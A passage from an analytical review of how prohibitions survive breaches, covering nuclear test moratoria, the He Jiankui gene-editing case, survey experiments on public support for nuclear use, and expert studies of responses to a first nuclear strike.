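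Most specialists expect that if the United States tested, other countries would follow and use the opportunity to catch up (Losey 2025, *Experts*). The United States has carried out more than a thousand tests and China 45, so China has more to learn from new ones. Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний* reports a November 2026 interview in which Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that monitors the test ban, warned of a "domino effect" that could get out of control. Floyd and the specialists want to prevent tests, so they have a reason to stress the danger. But Russia has made the same prediction about its own behaviour. Comănescu (2026), in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, quotes the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov as saying that Russia would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" countermeasures if anyone tested.

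This kind of threat may help keep the moratorium in place, since an American president knows he would not be testing alone. But the threat would also make it harder for Russia to respond as the United States did to the French tests of 1995.

Governments have not given up on the moratorium. Russia still runs 32 monitoring stations for the test-ban organisation and sends it their data, Floyd told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part in a practice inspection in Namibia that month. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

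### The first gene-edited babies

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors already had a simpler way to prevent him from passing it to his children. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural mutation they were meant to copy.

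Scientists condemned him almost at once. The organisers of a genome-editing conference in Hong Kong, where he presented his work that week, called it irresponsible, and more than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a statement against it. His university dismissed him. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and gave two colleagues shorter sentences. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited human embryo.

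In June 2019, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he planned to follow He by implanting edited embryos. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he did not go ahead. No one has announced another birth from an edited embryo since the He case, although a clinic that had secretly tried would have strong reason to stay silent.

By 2026 the restraint was under pressure again, this time from people who want to change the rules. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes two American companies, Origin Genomics in New York and Preventive in San Francisco. Origin tests its gene editors on stem cells from embryos donated by couples with inherited diseases. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes to persuade Congress to lift a ban that prevents the US drug regulator from considering trials with edited embryos. She was personally involved with He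 after his release but says he has no part in the company.

In Sauer's terms, He Jiankui violated the norm and Tie is contesting it. He worked largely in secret, and almost nobody defended him. Tie argues openly that if editing proves safe, it would be unethical not to pursue it. TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* reports that she calls embryo editing a "moral imperative", and mentions a July 2026 European survey that found more people in favour of it than against. The germline case therefore supports Sauer's view that a norm can survive a violation and still be vulnerable to a later challenge to its validity.

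The technology has also changed. A newer method, base editing, rewrites a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Centrum.cz's *Vědci opravili gen v lidském embryu* describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers changed every copy of a target gene in some embryos. But they found unintended changes, and cells within the same embryo that carried different edits. Most scientists still think it is too early to try for a pregnancy, according to NPR, and critics fear clinics will open wherever the rules are loosest.

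### Why some breaches spread

Fear of falling behind best explains the pattern. In 1961 the United States faced an enemy that was learning from dozens of explosions while American laboratories waited. Pakistan had fought three wars with India before 1998 and could not let India appear to be the region's only nuclear power. By contrast, the United States lost little by ignoring French tests in the Pacific, and no country became weaker when a Chinese laboratory edited human embryos. CRISPR was cheap and many laboratories could have copied He Jiankui, so a lack of means does not explain why they held back.

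Punishment explains the record less well. Pakistan tested even though it could see the sanctions India was facing, and North Korea tested five more times after its first sanctions. He Jiankui's prison sentence may have frightened other scientists, but most of them already thought he had done wrong. Governments also had authority over He and over Rebrikov, who stopped when his own health ministry objected, but nobody had that kind of authority over Khrushchev.

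Agreement that an act is wrong seems to matter most when the agreement is specific. In 1961, many people thought it wrong to spread radioactive dust over other people's children, though few thought testing a bomb was wrong in itself. Kennedy took care to promise that his first tests would produce no fallout, and the restraint that returned in 1963 covered the tests that produced most of the fallout. Once testing moved underground, much of the public lost interest, and the tests continued for almost thirty years.

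The objection to He Jiankui was partly of this kind too. Many scientists said that editing embryos was unsafe or premature, not that it would always be wrong, and that objection weakens as the methods improve. The nuclear taboo would have a similar problem if people came to see it mainly as an objection to fallout and civilian deaths, because a small strike on a deep bunker might then seem as acceptable as Kennedy's tests in Nevada.

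## Survey experiments: what the public would accept after a nuclear use

Researchers can ask people whether they would accept a small strike on a deep bunker, or a nuclear reply to somebody else's strike. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) cites a database of about ninety academic articles on the nuclear taboo from the past decade, more than 40 percent of which relied mainly on surveys.

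Many of these surveys are experiments. Respondents read a short account of a crisis, called a vignette, and say what they would want their government to do. The researchers write several versions that differ in one detail, such as how many soldiers would die, and randomly assign one to each respondent. The groups should then be alike on average except for that detail, so a difference between their answers measures its effect. If 30 percent of one group favours a strike and 45 percent of another does, the detail raised support by about 15 points. This difference is usually more trustworthy than either percentage, because both percentages depend on how the researchers wrote the rest of the vignette.

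### Support for using the bomb first

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) asked Americans how their government should destroy a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory, and varied how likely nuclear and conventional strikes were to succeed. When both were equally likely to work, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike was only half as likely to work, about half preferred the nuclear strike. The paper concluded that the American public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness.

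The reasons opponents gave are more relevant to what would follow a breach. According to Press and colleagues, opponents seemed to object mainly because an American strike might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This is Sagan's worry about precedent, and it would weaken once another country had used the bomb, while an objection that nuclear use is wrong in itself would not weaken in the same way.

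In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) gave Americans a choice like the one the US government believed it faced in 1945. In their scenario, the United States is at war with Iran, and a ground assault on Tehran would kill 20,000 American soldiers. The president could instead drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. One group read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and another that it would kill 2 million. About 60 percent of each group approved of the attack.

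Fewer people preferred a nuclear strike than would support a president who had ordered one. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that 55.6 percent preferred a strike that killed 100,000 people to a ground war, and 47.7 percent preferred a strike that killed 2 million. About 60 percent would support a president who had ordered the strike. So roughly one respondent in eight seems to have been willing to back a strike that killed 2 million people without preferring it. A government that used a nuclear weapon could therefore expect some public acceptance just because it had already acted.

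In a third version, conventional bombing would kill the 100,000 civilians, and 67 percent preferred it to the ground war. That was about 11 points more than for the nuclear strike with the same death toll. The gap is a rough measure of how much people minded the weapon itself, though it may overstate the moral part of the objection. The Journalist's Resource reports that most people who opposed the air strikes thought them unethical, but that they judged nuclear and conventional strikes about equally harshly when the death toll was the same. Most of the moral objection was to killing civilians, which supports the fear that a nuclear strike on a remote bunker, with few civilians nearby, would meet little public resistance.

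Later work casts doubt on the idea that the Iran results show people calmly trading foreign lives for American ones. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) gave 2,957 Americans one of 14 versions of the Iran story. Some versions said the ground war would kill 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 American soldiers, while others gave no number and mentioned only public opposition and political tension. The bomb would again kill 100,000 or 2 million civilians, and the United States would win the war either way.

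A significant number of respondents backed a nuclear strike even when it offered little military benefit, saving only 100 soldiers and killing 2 million civilians, or 20,000 for each soldier saved. Support was also higher for a strike that reduced American deaths from 8,000 to zero than for one that reduced them from 20,000 to 12,000, although each would save 8,000 soldiers.

Slovic and colleagues later showed the same respondents both nuclear options. They had predicted that the bomb killing 100,000 people would gain support because it looked mild beside the deadlier one, and they report that people appalled by thousands of civilian deaths may come to accept a strike as a "lesser evil" when the alternative would kill millions. Similarly, after one country had destroyed a city with a nuclear weapon, another government might be able to present its own smaller strike as moderate. But the experiment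 compared two options in one war, so it does not test whether people would also compare a new strike with one from an earlier war.

Some respondents seem to ignore the number of victims. In a 2019 survey of 3,000 Americans reported in The National Interest's *Poll*, 33 percent supported a preventive nuclear strike on North Korea, and support hardly changed when the expected death toll rose from 15,000 to 1.1 million.

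Americans answer differently when asked about a general rule, so these studies do not show that they have no nuclear taboo. The Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024) surveyed 750 serving or former members of the US military and 750 people from the general population. According to UMass Amherst, where the lab is based, 83 percent said that it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area where civilians live. The Iran studies had different respondents, but two samples of Americans are unlikely to differ so much by chance. Many people probably hold the rule sincerely but make an exception when a scenario gives them a reason, and a government defending a first use would try to give them such a reason.

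### Support after somebody else has used it

Most experiments measure support for breaking the record of non-use. Far fewer use scenarios in which someone has already broken it, and those mostly measure support for nuclear reprisal, which Tannenwald's definition of the taboo does not forbid. People who favour a reprisal may still think the first user did wrong, so their answers are better evidence of whether that war would escalate than of whether the belief that first use is wrong would survive.

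For *Under the Umbrella* (2022), Allison, Herzog and Ko showed 6,623 Americans, Japanese and South Koreans realistic emergency alerts about a North Korean missile attack on a US ally. Support for a nuclear reprisal was higher when North Korea used nuclear weapons in the attack, but it remained limited in all three countries. The deaths of American troops stationed in the ally's territory did not increase Americans' support for a nuclear reprisal. This is surprising because the United States keeps troops in allied countries partly so that an attack would kill Americans and draw their country in.

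The comparison is useful because the North Korean attack is nuclear in only some versions of the alert, so the researchers can measure how a first nuclear use changes people's views. The result is moderately reassuring, because although people became more willing to use nuclear weapons after an enemy had, most did not demand that their side do the same. South Koreans and Japanese also have a reason for caution that most Americans lack, since they live within easy range of any weapons North Korea has left.

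The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Hesitant to Use Nuclear Weapons to Defend Allies* reports a poll in which about four in ten Republicans and Democrats and three in ten independents supported using nuclear weapons to defend allies. Among these supporters, Democrats and independents were more likely to support use only if Russia had used nuclear weapons first, while Republicans were more divided over whether that mattered. Some people would therefore accept a nuclear strike only after an enemy's first use, while others would accept one even without it.

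An adversary's behaviour before any strike may also affect public support for nuclear use. Lauren Sukin, who co-wrote *Atomic responsiveness*, found in an earlier experiment with Americans and South Koreans that support for nuclear strikes fell when an adversary signalled nuclear restraint. A first use would signal the opposite. If people hold back partly because they expect the other side to, this finding is evidence for the reciprocity that Tannenwald associates with a tradition.

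Smetana and colleagues studied people closer to government: 103 members of the British parliament, and 420 US and 406 British government employees in policy roles. Participants imagined advising the president or prime minister in three crises. In the first, Iran attacks American or British bases with nerve agents and kills about 4,700 troops and 6,100 local civilians. In the second, North Korea fires two nuclear missiles at a carrier group and the South Korean port of Busan, killing more than 42,000 people. In the third, Pakistan drops four small nuclear bombs on Indian barracks in Kashmir.

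The researchers randomly varied the result of an invented opinion poll. In the Iranian crisis, the poll showed either that 81 percent of the public supported a nuclear response or that 81 percent opposed one. The figures for the other two crises were almost the same.

| Share of each group | Public opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely to advise a nuclear strike on Iran** | | |
| US government employees | 34% | 57% |
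| UK government employees | 26% | 42% |
| UK parliamentarians | 19% | 35% |
| **Thought India's leader likely to prefer nuclear retaliation** | | |
| US government employees | 61% | 82% |
| UK government employees | 58% | 83% |
| UK parliamentarians | 64% | 77% |

Participants were more willing to advise a nuclear strike after North Korea had used nuclear weapons than they were in the Iranian crisis. The poll also influenced them less, shifting their advice by only 9 to 11 points, and the shift was statistically significant only among British government employees. Smetana and colleagues suggest that public opinion may matter less once someone has broken the taboo.

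That explanation is plausible, but the two crises differ in other ways. The North Korean attack killed about four times as many people as the Iranian one, and North Korea still had nuclear weapons it could fire. An adviser might want to destroy those weapons quickly without caring about the taboo at all. To isolate the effect of the breach, an experiment would have to compare two North Korean attacks with the same death toll, one nuclear and one conventional.

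In the Indian crisis, 58 to 64 percent of participants thought India's prime minister would probably prefer a nuclear response, even when 82 percent of Indians opposed one. If Pakistani generals expected the same in a real war, they might fire more of their weapons before India could destroy them.

Smetana and colleagues also came close to testing whether one nuclear use makes another seem more acceptable. Some participants read about North Korea's nuclear attack before they read about Iran, and others read about Iran first. If thinking about one nuclear use weakened people's restraint in general, those who read about North Korea first should have been more willing to use nuclear weapons against Iran. The order made no significant difference, which is weak evidence against the theory that a single strike makes others thinkable. But the researchers varied the order only as a routine check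 and didn't tell participants that the two crises happened in the same world. Reading a page about an imaginary attack is also a very weak substitute for living after a real one.

### What bystanders would accept

A reprisal concerns only the countries at war. The norm's recovery depends much more on how everyone else responds, especially whether they condemn a nuclear strike by a friendly country. In 1950, the American planning document NSC 68 predicted that people abroad would be more likely than Americans to doubt that a nuclear war against the Soviet Union was just. Schwartz (2024) tested whether people judge a foreign country's nuclear use more harshly than their own country's.

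He ran experiments in the United States and India in which respondents read about a country considering a nuclear strike, for example in a war with Iran or against a terrorist group's buried laboratory. He randomly varied the country and kept everything else the same. In Lawfare, a national security publication, he reports that support was no lower when an ally or partner carried out the strike than when the respondents' own country did. Between 37 and 54 percent supported nuclear use by these foreign countries.

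In some of Schwartz's scenarios, about half the public in a country allied with the attacker would have accepted its nuclear strike. This is one of the more worrying findings for anyone who expects shared revulsion to restore restraint. Paul's account relies on damage to the user's reputation, and Sauer's relies on other states refusing to accept the strike. A government that wanted to stand by its ally could point to this public support, although just as many voters might be angry with it for doing so.

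None of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons, so his results apply best to a strike like the one on Pickaxe Mountain. They do not cover a strike by a country that respondents dislike, which respondents might condemn much more strongly. He also asked people about a strike before it happened. Allied publics might support a strike in advance and then turn against it when they saw its effects or when their own country had to take in refugees.

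People outside the United States and India seem to reason in broadly similar ways. In *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?*, Smetana and Onderco asked Russians about nuclear and conventional strikes in a war with NATO. Respondents had similar worries about both, chiefly civilian casualties and the victims' suffering. Smetana and colleagues also cite work by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino that found less support for nuclear use in Britain than in the United States, France or Israel. If public reactions help to restore the norm, the response to a first use might vary a good deal even among Western democracies.

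### Whether leaders think like the public

Critics have long objected that these surveys sample the wrong people, because voters do not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Press and colleagues suggested that leaders might not differ dramatically from the public, but later studies contradict this. According to Smetana and colleagues, surveys of German and British parliamentarians found significant gaps between their views and the public's, and earlier research found that elites strongly dislike using nuclear weapons even when doing so offers a major military advantage.

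However, their results show that this dislike has limits. When the public was in favour, 57 percent of the American government employees were likely to advise a nuclear strike on a country that had no nuclear weapons. Many of these employees presumably work on domestic policy and have never thought much about nuclear war. They are closer to power than a random voter, but much further from it than the few people who would advise the president on a strike.

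The parliamentary results are also uncertain. The 16-point difference over Iran fell just short of statistical significance. If the 103 British parliamentarians were split evenly between the two polls, that difference amounts to about eight people.

Public opinion might still influence leaders who do not share it, as *Atomic responsiveness* suggests, but probably less than the table implies. The two invented polls put at least 81 percent of the public on opposite sides, and moving from one to the other raised support for the nuclear option against Iran by 16 to 23 points. If the effect is proportional, a ten-point shift in public opinion would change the advice of only about 3 or 4 percent of participants. Real polls on nuclear use are often close to evenly split, so a leader could find support in them for either decision.

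### What a vignette leaves out

Respondents fill gaps in a survey's story with their own guesses. 38 North's *A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* (2019) criticises the North Korean survey because its story said little about diplomacy or American deterrence and did not explain why North Korea's leader would risk an attack that would probably destroy his regime. One respondent favoured a strike because they put the chance of retaliation at 10 percent with a strike and 100 percent without one. Support for a strike from someone who believes war is certain anyway does not show that they prefer war to peace.

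Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object more generally that invented scenarios have no real political stakes. Before the 2016 US presidential election, they ran an experiment using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons, so that respondents reacted to a real candidate who was challenging the norms. Many people would likewise judge a first use partly by who had ordered it, and their view could harden or change as their party took a position.

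Small additions to a survey's scenario can change the answers considerably. A scholar replicating the Iran study rejected its conclusion outright in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Americans “Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians”?* (2019). Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery found that support for bombing an Iranian city fell when they reminded respondents of the legal and ethical rules against attacking civilians. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that vivid descriptions of what a nuclear explosion does to people reduced both preference for a strike and approval of it.

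Within hours of a real strike, people would see photographs and videos of burned survivors, so support might fall well below the levels in these surveys. But the images could also make people want revenge, especially if the victims were from their own country. Sagan and Valentino think their experiment understates the public's willingness to use nuclear weapons, because a survey cannot recreate the urgency and emotion of 1945.

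Images of a nuclear strike seem likely to strengthen the norm in countries outside the war and weaken restraint in the country under attack, where it matters most. People outside the war would mostly see suffering, while people in the attacked country would also see an enemy. Both effects would be weak if the images showed little more than a cloud over a mountain, as they might after a strike on an underground bunker.

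### Lasting damage to the norm

Hardly any of this research measures lasting damage to the norm. Most experiments record one answer, minutes after the respondent has read about one crisis. They cannot show whether people would still condemn nuclear use five years after a breach, or whether they would tolerate it in an unrelated war.

A better experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could tell only some respondents that a country had used a nuclear weapon several years earlier, then have all of them read about the same new crisis between other countries. They could also vary whether the first user had won its war or suffered heavy sanctions, to test Paul's and Quester's claim that the outcome matters. The answers would still be hypothetical, but they would address whether an earlier nuclear use changes what people would accept in a later crisis.

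The only real evidence on lasting attitudes comes from the bombing of Japan. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that 4.3 percent of Americans said in 1945 that the United States should not have used any atomic bombs, a share that rose to 14.4 percent in 2015 and 36.7 percent in 2024. Support for a demonstration strike fell from 31.6 percent in 2015 to 20.9 percent in 2024, so some of the new opponents may be people who would earlier have chosen a demonstration. It isn't clear what they would have wanted if Japan had refused to surrender after a demonstration.

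Americans in 1945 were judging their own victory in a terrible war, and for years they saw few pictures of the victims. People today would see a new attack almost as it happened and might turn against it much sooner. But a poll in the first week after Hiroshima would have been a very poor guide to what Americans think of the bombing now, and a poll in the first week after a new nuclear strike could be just as misleading.

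## Expert scenario studies: which use and which response would do the most damage

A survey can vary only one or two details of an imagined attack at a time. Specialists have tried to compare whole scenarios, asking which nuclear use would weaken the norm most and which response would limit the damage. Their answers are informed judgements, since there are no past cases to check them against, but they cover conditions that general predictions of collapse or recovery leave out.

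Quester wanted governments to prepare for a nuclear event, though he thought one would probably not happen for decades. In 2005 he put the chance of reaching 2045, a century after Nagasaki, without such an event at three in five. Most people he told thought this too optimistic. He showed no calculation, and he was writing before North Korea's first nuclear test and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If the risk is spread evenly over the forty years, his estimate works out to about 1.3 percent a year. Because no state has used a nuclear weapon since he wrote, the same rate would now give almost a four in five chance of reaching 2045. But this figure still depends on his old guess, and the risk may change from year to year.

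### The circumstances of the strike

Quester and Fitzpatrick both think the effect of a first use would depend on its circumstances, and they pick out much the same ones, including who attacks. Fitzpatrick expects the worst rupture if the attacker is one of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, especially if the victim has no nuclear weapons. The treaty accepts those five arsenals and forbids its other members to build their own. Many of those members would think the attacker had betrayed them and might revolt against the whole arrangement. He expects the strongest revolt if the strike looked like part of a clash of civilisations, for example if a mostly white country attacked a mostly Muslim one.

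The reaction would also depend on which country was attacked. Quester thinks a North Korean strike on Japan would cause more outrage than one on another country, because Japan is the only country that has suffered nuclear attacks. A victim with many friends abroad would receive more sympathy than an isolated one, and people would care less about a country they thought had brought the attack on itself.

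A first nuclear use could kill anywhere from no one to millions of people. Quester thinks people would also ask whether more strikes were coming. They might stay fairly calm if a single explosion looked like an aberration, but not if the attacker threatened to continue. If two countries were destroying each other's cities, outside powers might find it more urgent to stop the war than to punish whoever started it. So in the deadliest wars, the first user might face no separate penalty for going first.

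Both writers also consider what the attacker was defending. Fitzpatrick expects less revulsion if a country used nuclear weapons as a true last resort to ensure its survival, but he thinks such a strike would encourage other countries to rely on nuclear weapons. A preventive strike would be harder to justify. He thinks the world would demand unassailable proof of the danger because of the false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. An attack on Pickaxe Mountain would face this demand.

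The experts give great weight to whether the attacker succeeds. For Fitzpatrick, success could mean winning the war, stopping an invasion or forcing a ceasefire. He thinks the best way to restore the taboo might be for other countries to defeat the attacker together. It would also help if the leader who ordered the strike lost power or stood trial for a war crime, and if the attacker had to pay compensation. In 1995 the United States declared that the permanent members of the Security Council would have to act at once if anyone used nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This promise would be hard to keep if the attacker were a permanent member, because it could veto the Council's response.

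Another problem is that governments would find it hard to punish a last-resort strike, the use that people would find easiest to forgive. Suppose a country used a nuclear weapon to stop an invasion that was about to destroy it. To protect the norm, other governments would want the strike to fail, but then the invader would win. Few of them would help the invader just to show that using nuclear weapons brings no advantage.

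### Why a careful strike might do more harm

Fitzpatrick describes what he calls a moral paradox. Suppose a government uses a small, accurate nuclear bomb against a military target and kills few civilians. It can claim that the strike was necessary, did no more damage than its aim justified, and spared civilians as far as possible, which are the usual tests of a just act of war. The immediate stigma would be weaker than if the government had burned a city. But Fitzpatrick argues that the more restraint and responsibility the attacker shows, the more likely it is to break the taboo beyond repair, because such a strike introduces "shades of grey" into a rule that had been absolute.

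He sees a similar danger for deterrence, because a strike that did little more damage than conventional bombs could make nuclear threats less frightening. He concedes in a footnote that such a strike could also make the attacker's threats to use large weapons more believable.

Quester sees the same kind of strike as a reason to redraw the taboo to permit such uses. He also suggests that when it is unclear whether anyone has broken the taboo, the best policy may be to encourage the world to decide that nobody has. This seems sensible if nobody can tell whether a large explosion was nuclear, but it is much riskier when everyone knows that it was. If the world excused that strike, the next government would only need to show that its own was similar to have it excused too.

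Fitzpatrick's paradox is persuasive about bystanders, since Schwartz's surveys suggest that many people would accept a friendly country's strike on a military target. A careful strike would therefore set the more dangerous precedent, but a horrifying one would be more dangerous in the war where it happened. Its victims might retaliate, as the British bombed German cities despite their revulsion at the Blitz, and horror in other countries would do nothing to stop the war.

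### More nuclear weapons or fewer

Fitzpatrick expects two opposed reactions to any nuclear use. Governments that felt threatened would rely more on nuclear weapons or try to acquire them. Pictures of the destruction would lead people in many countries to demand disarmament, especially in Japan and most of Europe, where support for arms control was already strong. He thinks governments might agree on tougher inspections and a ban on producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and the United States and Russia might make deeper cuts to their arsenals. He also expects demands for a general promise of no first use, unless the attacker were a country like China or India that had already made that promise and broken it.

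Both reactions could appear at once, in different places. Sweden and Switzerland considered building nuclear weapons in the 1950s, but Fitzpatrick doubts that a nuclear strike elsewhere would make them try again. He is more worried about the Middle East. He thinks Arab states would have been less likely to go without nuclear weapons if Israel had used one in the 1973 war.

The war in Ukraine has produced a mild version of this split without any nuclear use. According to a summary in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War*, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog find that one group of states has concluded from the war that the world must ban nuclear weapons, and another that it must rely on them more. Opinion in nuclear-armed states and their allies seems to be moving toward deterrence. This evidence supports Fitzpatrick's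 forecast, but it mainly concerns who should have nuclear weapons, not whether anyone may use them first.

CIA analysts had made more specific forecasts decades earlier, in several declassified papers that the historian Jeffrey Michaels describes in Engelsberg Ideas' *Breaking the nuclear taboo*. In 1958 the agency expected that if the United States launched a nuclear strike on China to defend islands held by Taiwan, most allies would react very badly, but the governments of Taiwan and South Korea would be encouraged. It thought that heavy civilian deaths might force American troops out of their bases in Japan.

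In 1966 the CIA predicted that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would cause "widespread and fundamental revulsion". It expected NATO to be badly shaken and the United Nations to condemn the United States. It also expected pressure for disarmament and some momentum towards more states acquiring nuclear weapons, as in Fitzpatrick's later forecast. But it thought the Soviet Union would exploit the attack for propaganda and not use nuclear weapons itself, and that the war would continue.

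In a 1971 paper on a possible Soviet attack on China, the CIA was more pessimistic about imitation. It thought the United States would be more inclined to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam if the Soviet Union used them first. One likely reason is that the United States was already fighting a war there in which nuclear weapons were an option, while the Soviet Union in 1966 had no comparable war. If so, the number of nuclear states at war when someone breaks the taboo may matter as much as how shocked they are.

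Michaels thinks that a limited nuclear strike could open a short "policy window" in which governments would accept agreements they had previously refused. But he also thinks people might protest for a few weeks or months and then go back to normal, a possibility that most forecasts of collapse or renewal leave out. The treaties that Fitzpatrick imagines would take longer than a few months to negotiate, so campaigners would probably need drafts ready before the strike.

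### The 2019 workshop on North Korea

In April 2019, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory held a workshop on how the United States should respond if North Korea used nuclear weapons first. The proceedings by Hahn and colleagues list 28 participants, nine of whom worked for the laboratory. Most of the others came from American universities, research institutes and government agencies. Only Sauer came from an institution outside the United States.

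After talks by Tannenwald, Doyle, Sauer and Lantis, the participants discussed four imagined attacks. For each, they judged which response was most likely and which would do the least damage to the taboo. The organisers limited the attacks to between one and five weapons because they thought the US response to a large attack was less in doubt. In most of the scenarios, the North Korean regime believed its survival was at stake.

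| North Korean action | Most likely response | Response least harmful to the taboo |
|---|---|---|
| In a new Korean war, two nuclear weapons kill 50,000 troops and 10,000 civilians | A conventional strike to secure North Korea's nuclear weapons, and talks with regional powers, while reserving the right to use nuclear weapons | The same, while stressing the norm of non-use |
| A missile apparently aimed at San Diego fails or is shot down | An investigation, a warning that the United States would pre-empt another launch, and a diplomatic campaign against North Korea | The same |
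| Fearing overthrow, Kim Jong Un fires five nuclear weapons at targets in Japan, South Korea and Guam | Nuclear and conventional strikes on North Korea's leaders and nuclear arsenal | A conventional invasion with UN authorisation |
| A bomb made with North Korean material kills 10,000 people in Mobile, Alabama, after a terrorist group backed by Iran obtains it | Conventional attacks on North Korea, the terrorists and Iran | Diplomacy leading to punitive strikes with UN authorisation |

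The participants thought nuclear reprisal the most likely response in only one of the four scenarios. Hahn and colleagues warn that this result might reflect who took part. Some participants may also have confused the response they expected with the one they wanted. The organisers add that the group had no good reason to assume that conventional attacks would work in time, or that the UN would readily authorise them. Russia and China could each veto a resolution.

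The scenarios also make the result look more reassuring than it is. The missile aimed at San Diego never produces a nuclear explosion, and terrorists set off the bomb in Alabama. Only the other two scenarios are clear cases of a state using nuclear weapons in war, and participants expected a nuclear reprisal in one of them.

Sauer was much less hopeful about what a president would do. He argued that a non-nuclear response would be the most desirable but not the most likely, because the president alone decides. Sauer had little doubt that President Trump would take a nuclear option if he had one after a North Korean attack.

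The participants disagreed about whether the Department of Defense had any part in restoring the taboo. One said that the department "does not care about the taboo", and others pointed out that it had paid for the project. Hahn and colleagues recommend that the department prepare effective conventional responses in advance, because nobody could develop them during a fast-moving crisis. If a president's advisers have only a nuclear plan ready, the president may choose it for that reason alone.

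### The dispute over nuclear reprisal

In *Preserving the nuclear taboo after a nuclear first-use event* (2022), an article developed from his workshop talk, Doyle argues that nuclear reprisal might restore deterrence but could not preserve the taboo. Reprisal would confirm that nuclear weapons have a proper role in defending a country or its allies, and in his view nobody can enforce a taboo by doing what it forbids. He would instead respond with diplomatic and economic pressure combined with conventional force.

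This argument depends on what the taboo forbids. On Tannenwald's definition it forbids only first use, so a reprisal would not break it. Imprisoning kidnappers doesn't weaken the rule against kidnapping, because people see lawful punishment as a different act. At the workshop, Sauer guessed that after a real attack people would care little about the difference between first and second use. He may well be right, since a nuclear reprisal would look much less like lawful punishment than imprisonment does. The victim or its ally would carry it out without a trial, and it would probably kill many people who had no part in the first strike.

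The history of chemical weapons offers some support to each side. Restraint held in the Second World War even though many governments had kept the right to answer gas with gas, so a norm can survive while allowing reprisals in principle. But in the First World War, Britain's reprisal for the gas attack at Ypres helped make gas a normal weapon. One argument at the workshop was that nothing in this history suggests a country has to reply in kind to restore a norm, and the stronger treaty that followed Iraq's attacks fits that view.

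Some participants argued that a nuclear reprisal might restore the taboo by causing so much horror and fear. Hahn and colleagues mention a general version of this idea, that a taboo lasts only if somebody occasionally breaks it and reminds people why it exists, but they add that the first strike would already have done this. If that strike had destroyed a city, destroying a second one would teach people very little. If it had killed few people, a bloodier reprisal might increase revulsion, but much of it might be directed at the country that retaliated, and the original attacker could present itself as the victim.

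One participant suggested a massive nuclear strike on North Korea, after which the United States would immediately begin joining the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The strike was meant to remove the military danger, and permanent disarmament would then restore the taboo. But the United States would have to disarm while Russia and China kept their arsenals, and few governments would believe a promise to disarm from a country that had just used nuclear weapons on a large scale. Other leaders could also follow the American example by launching a strike, but then keep their weapons.

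A better argument for reprisal is that an unpunished first use would look like a success. Even the workshop's organisers say people must see any first use as a military and political failure. But this is an argument for defeating the attacker, which doesn't require nuclear weapons. Fitzpatrick also thinks non-nuclear punishment would strengthen the taboo more. And if a nuclear reprisal worked, it would show other governments that nuclear weapons are useful.

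It is much less clear that conventional forces could defeat the attacker. Hahn and colleagues see overwhelming difficulties and warn that a successful conventional campaign might provoke North Korea into using more nuclear weapons. They are not sure that nuclear weapons would work any better. Doyle's approach therefore looks most promising against an attacker with few weapons left. Trying to impose a clear defeat on Russia could lead to a much larger nuclear war, so other countries might have to rely on slower penalties such as sanctions and isolation.

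Sagan (2023), in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, takes a middle position. He would never use a nuclear weapon on a target that conventional weapons could destroy, and he rejects reprisals against civilians even if the enemy killed civilians first. These principles would rule out destroying a North Korean city in revenge, but they seem to allow a nuclear strike on a missile base too deep for conventional bombs. Such a strike would be much easier to defend morally than an attack on a city. It would also be the kind of careful strike that Fitzpatrick fears as a precedent, though other governments might see it as a weaker precedent because it answered a nuclear attack.

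Doyle seems right that a nuclear reprisal would be a poor way to restore the belief that nuclear use is wrong. But a president might order one for a different reason. If North Korea had twenty warheads left and only nuclear weapons could destroy them quickly, he might accept the damage to the norm in order to save several cities. The argument about the taboo doesn't show that he would be wrong, although he would need to be very sure that the strike would work.

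### Later studies of a world after nuclear use

Studies since Russia's invasion of Ukraine have paid more attention to winning or ending a war after nuclear use than to repairing the norm. For *Project Atom 2024*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, asked several experts to propose competing strategies for the United States after deterrence had failed. In the scenario, which Ford (2024) describes in *Challenges of Deterrence and Security upon Nuclear Use*, Russia and China use nuclear weapons at almost the same time against the United States and its allies in two separate wars.

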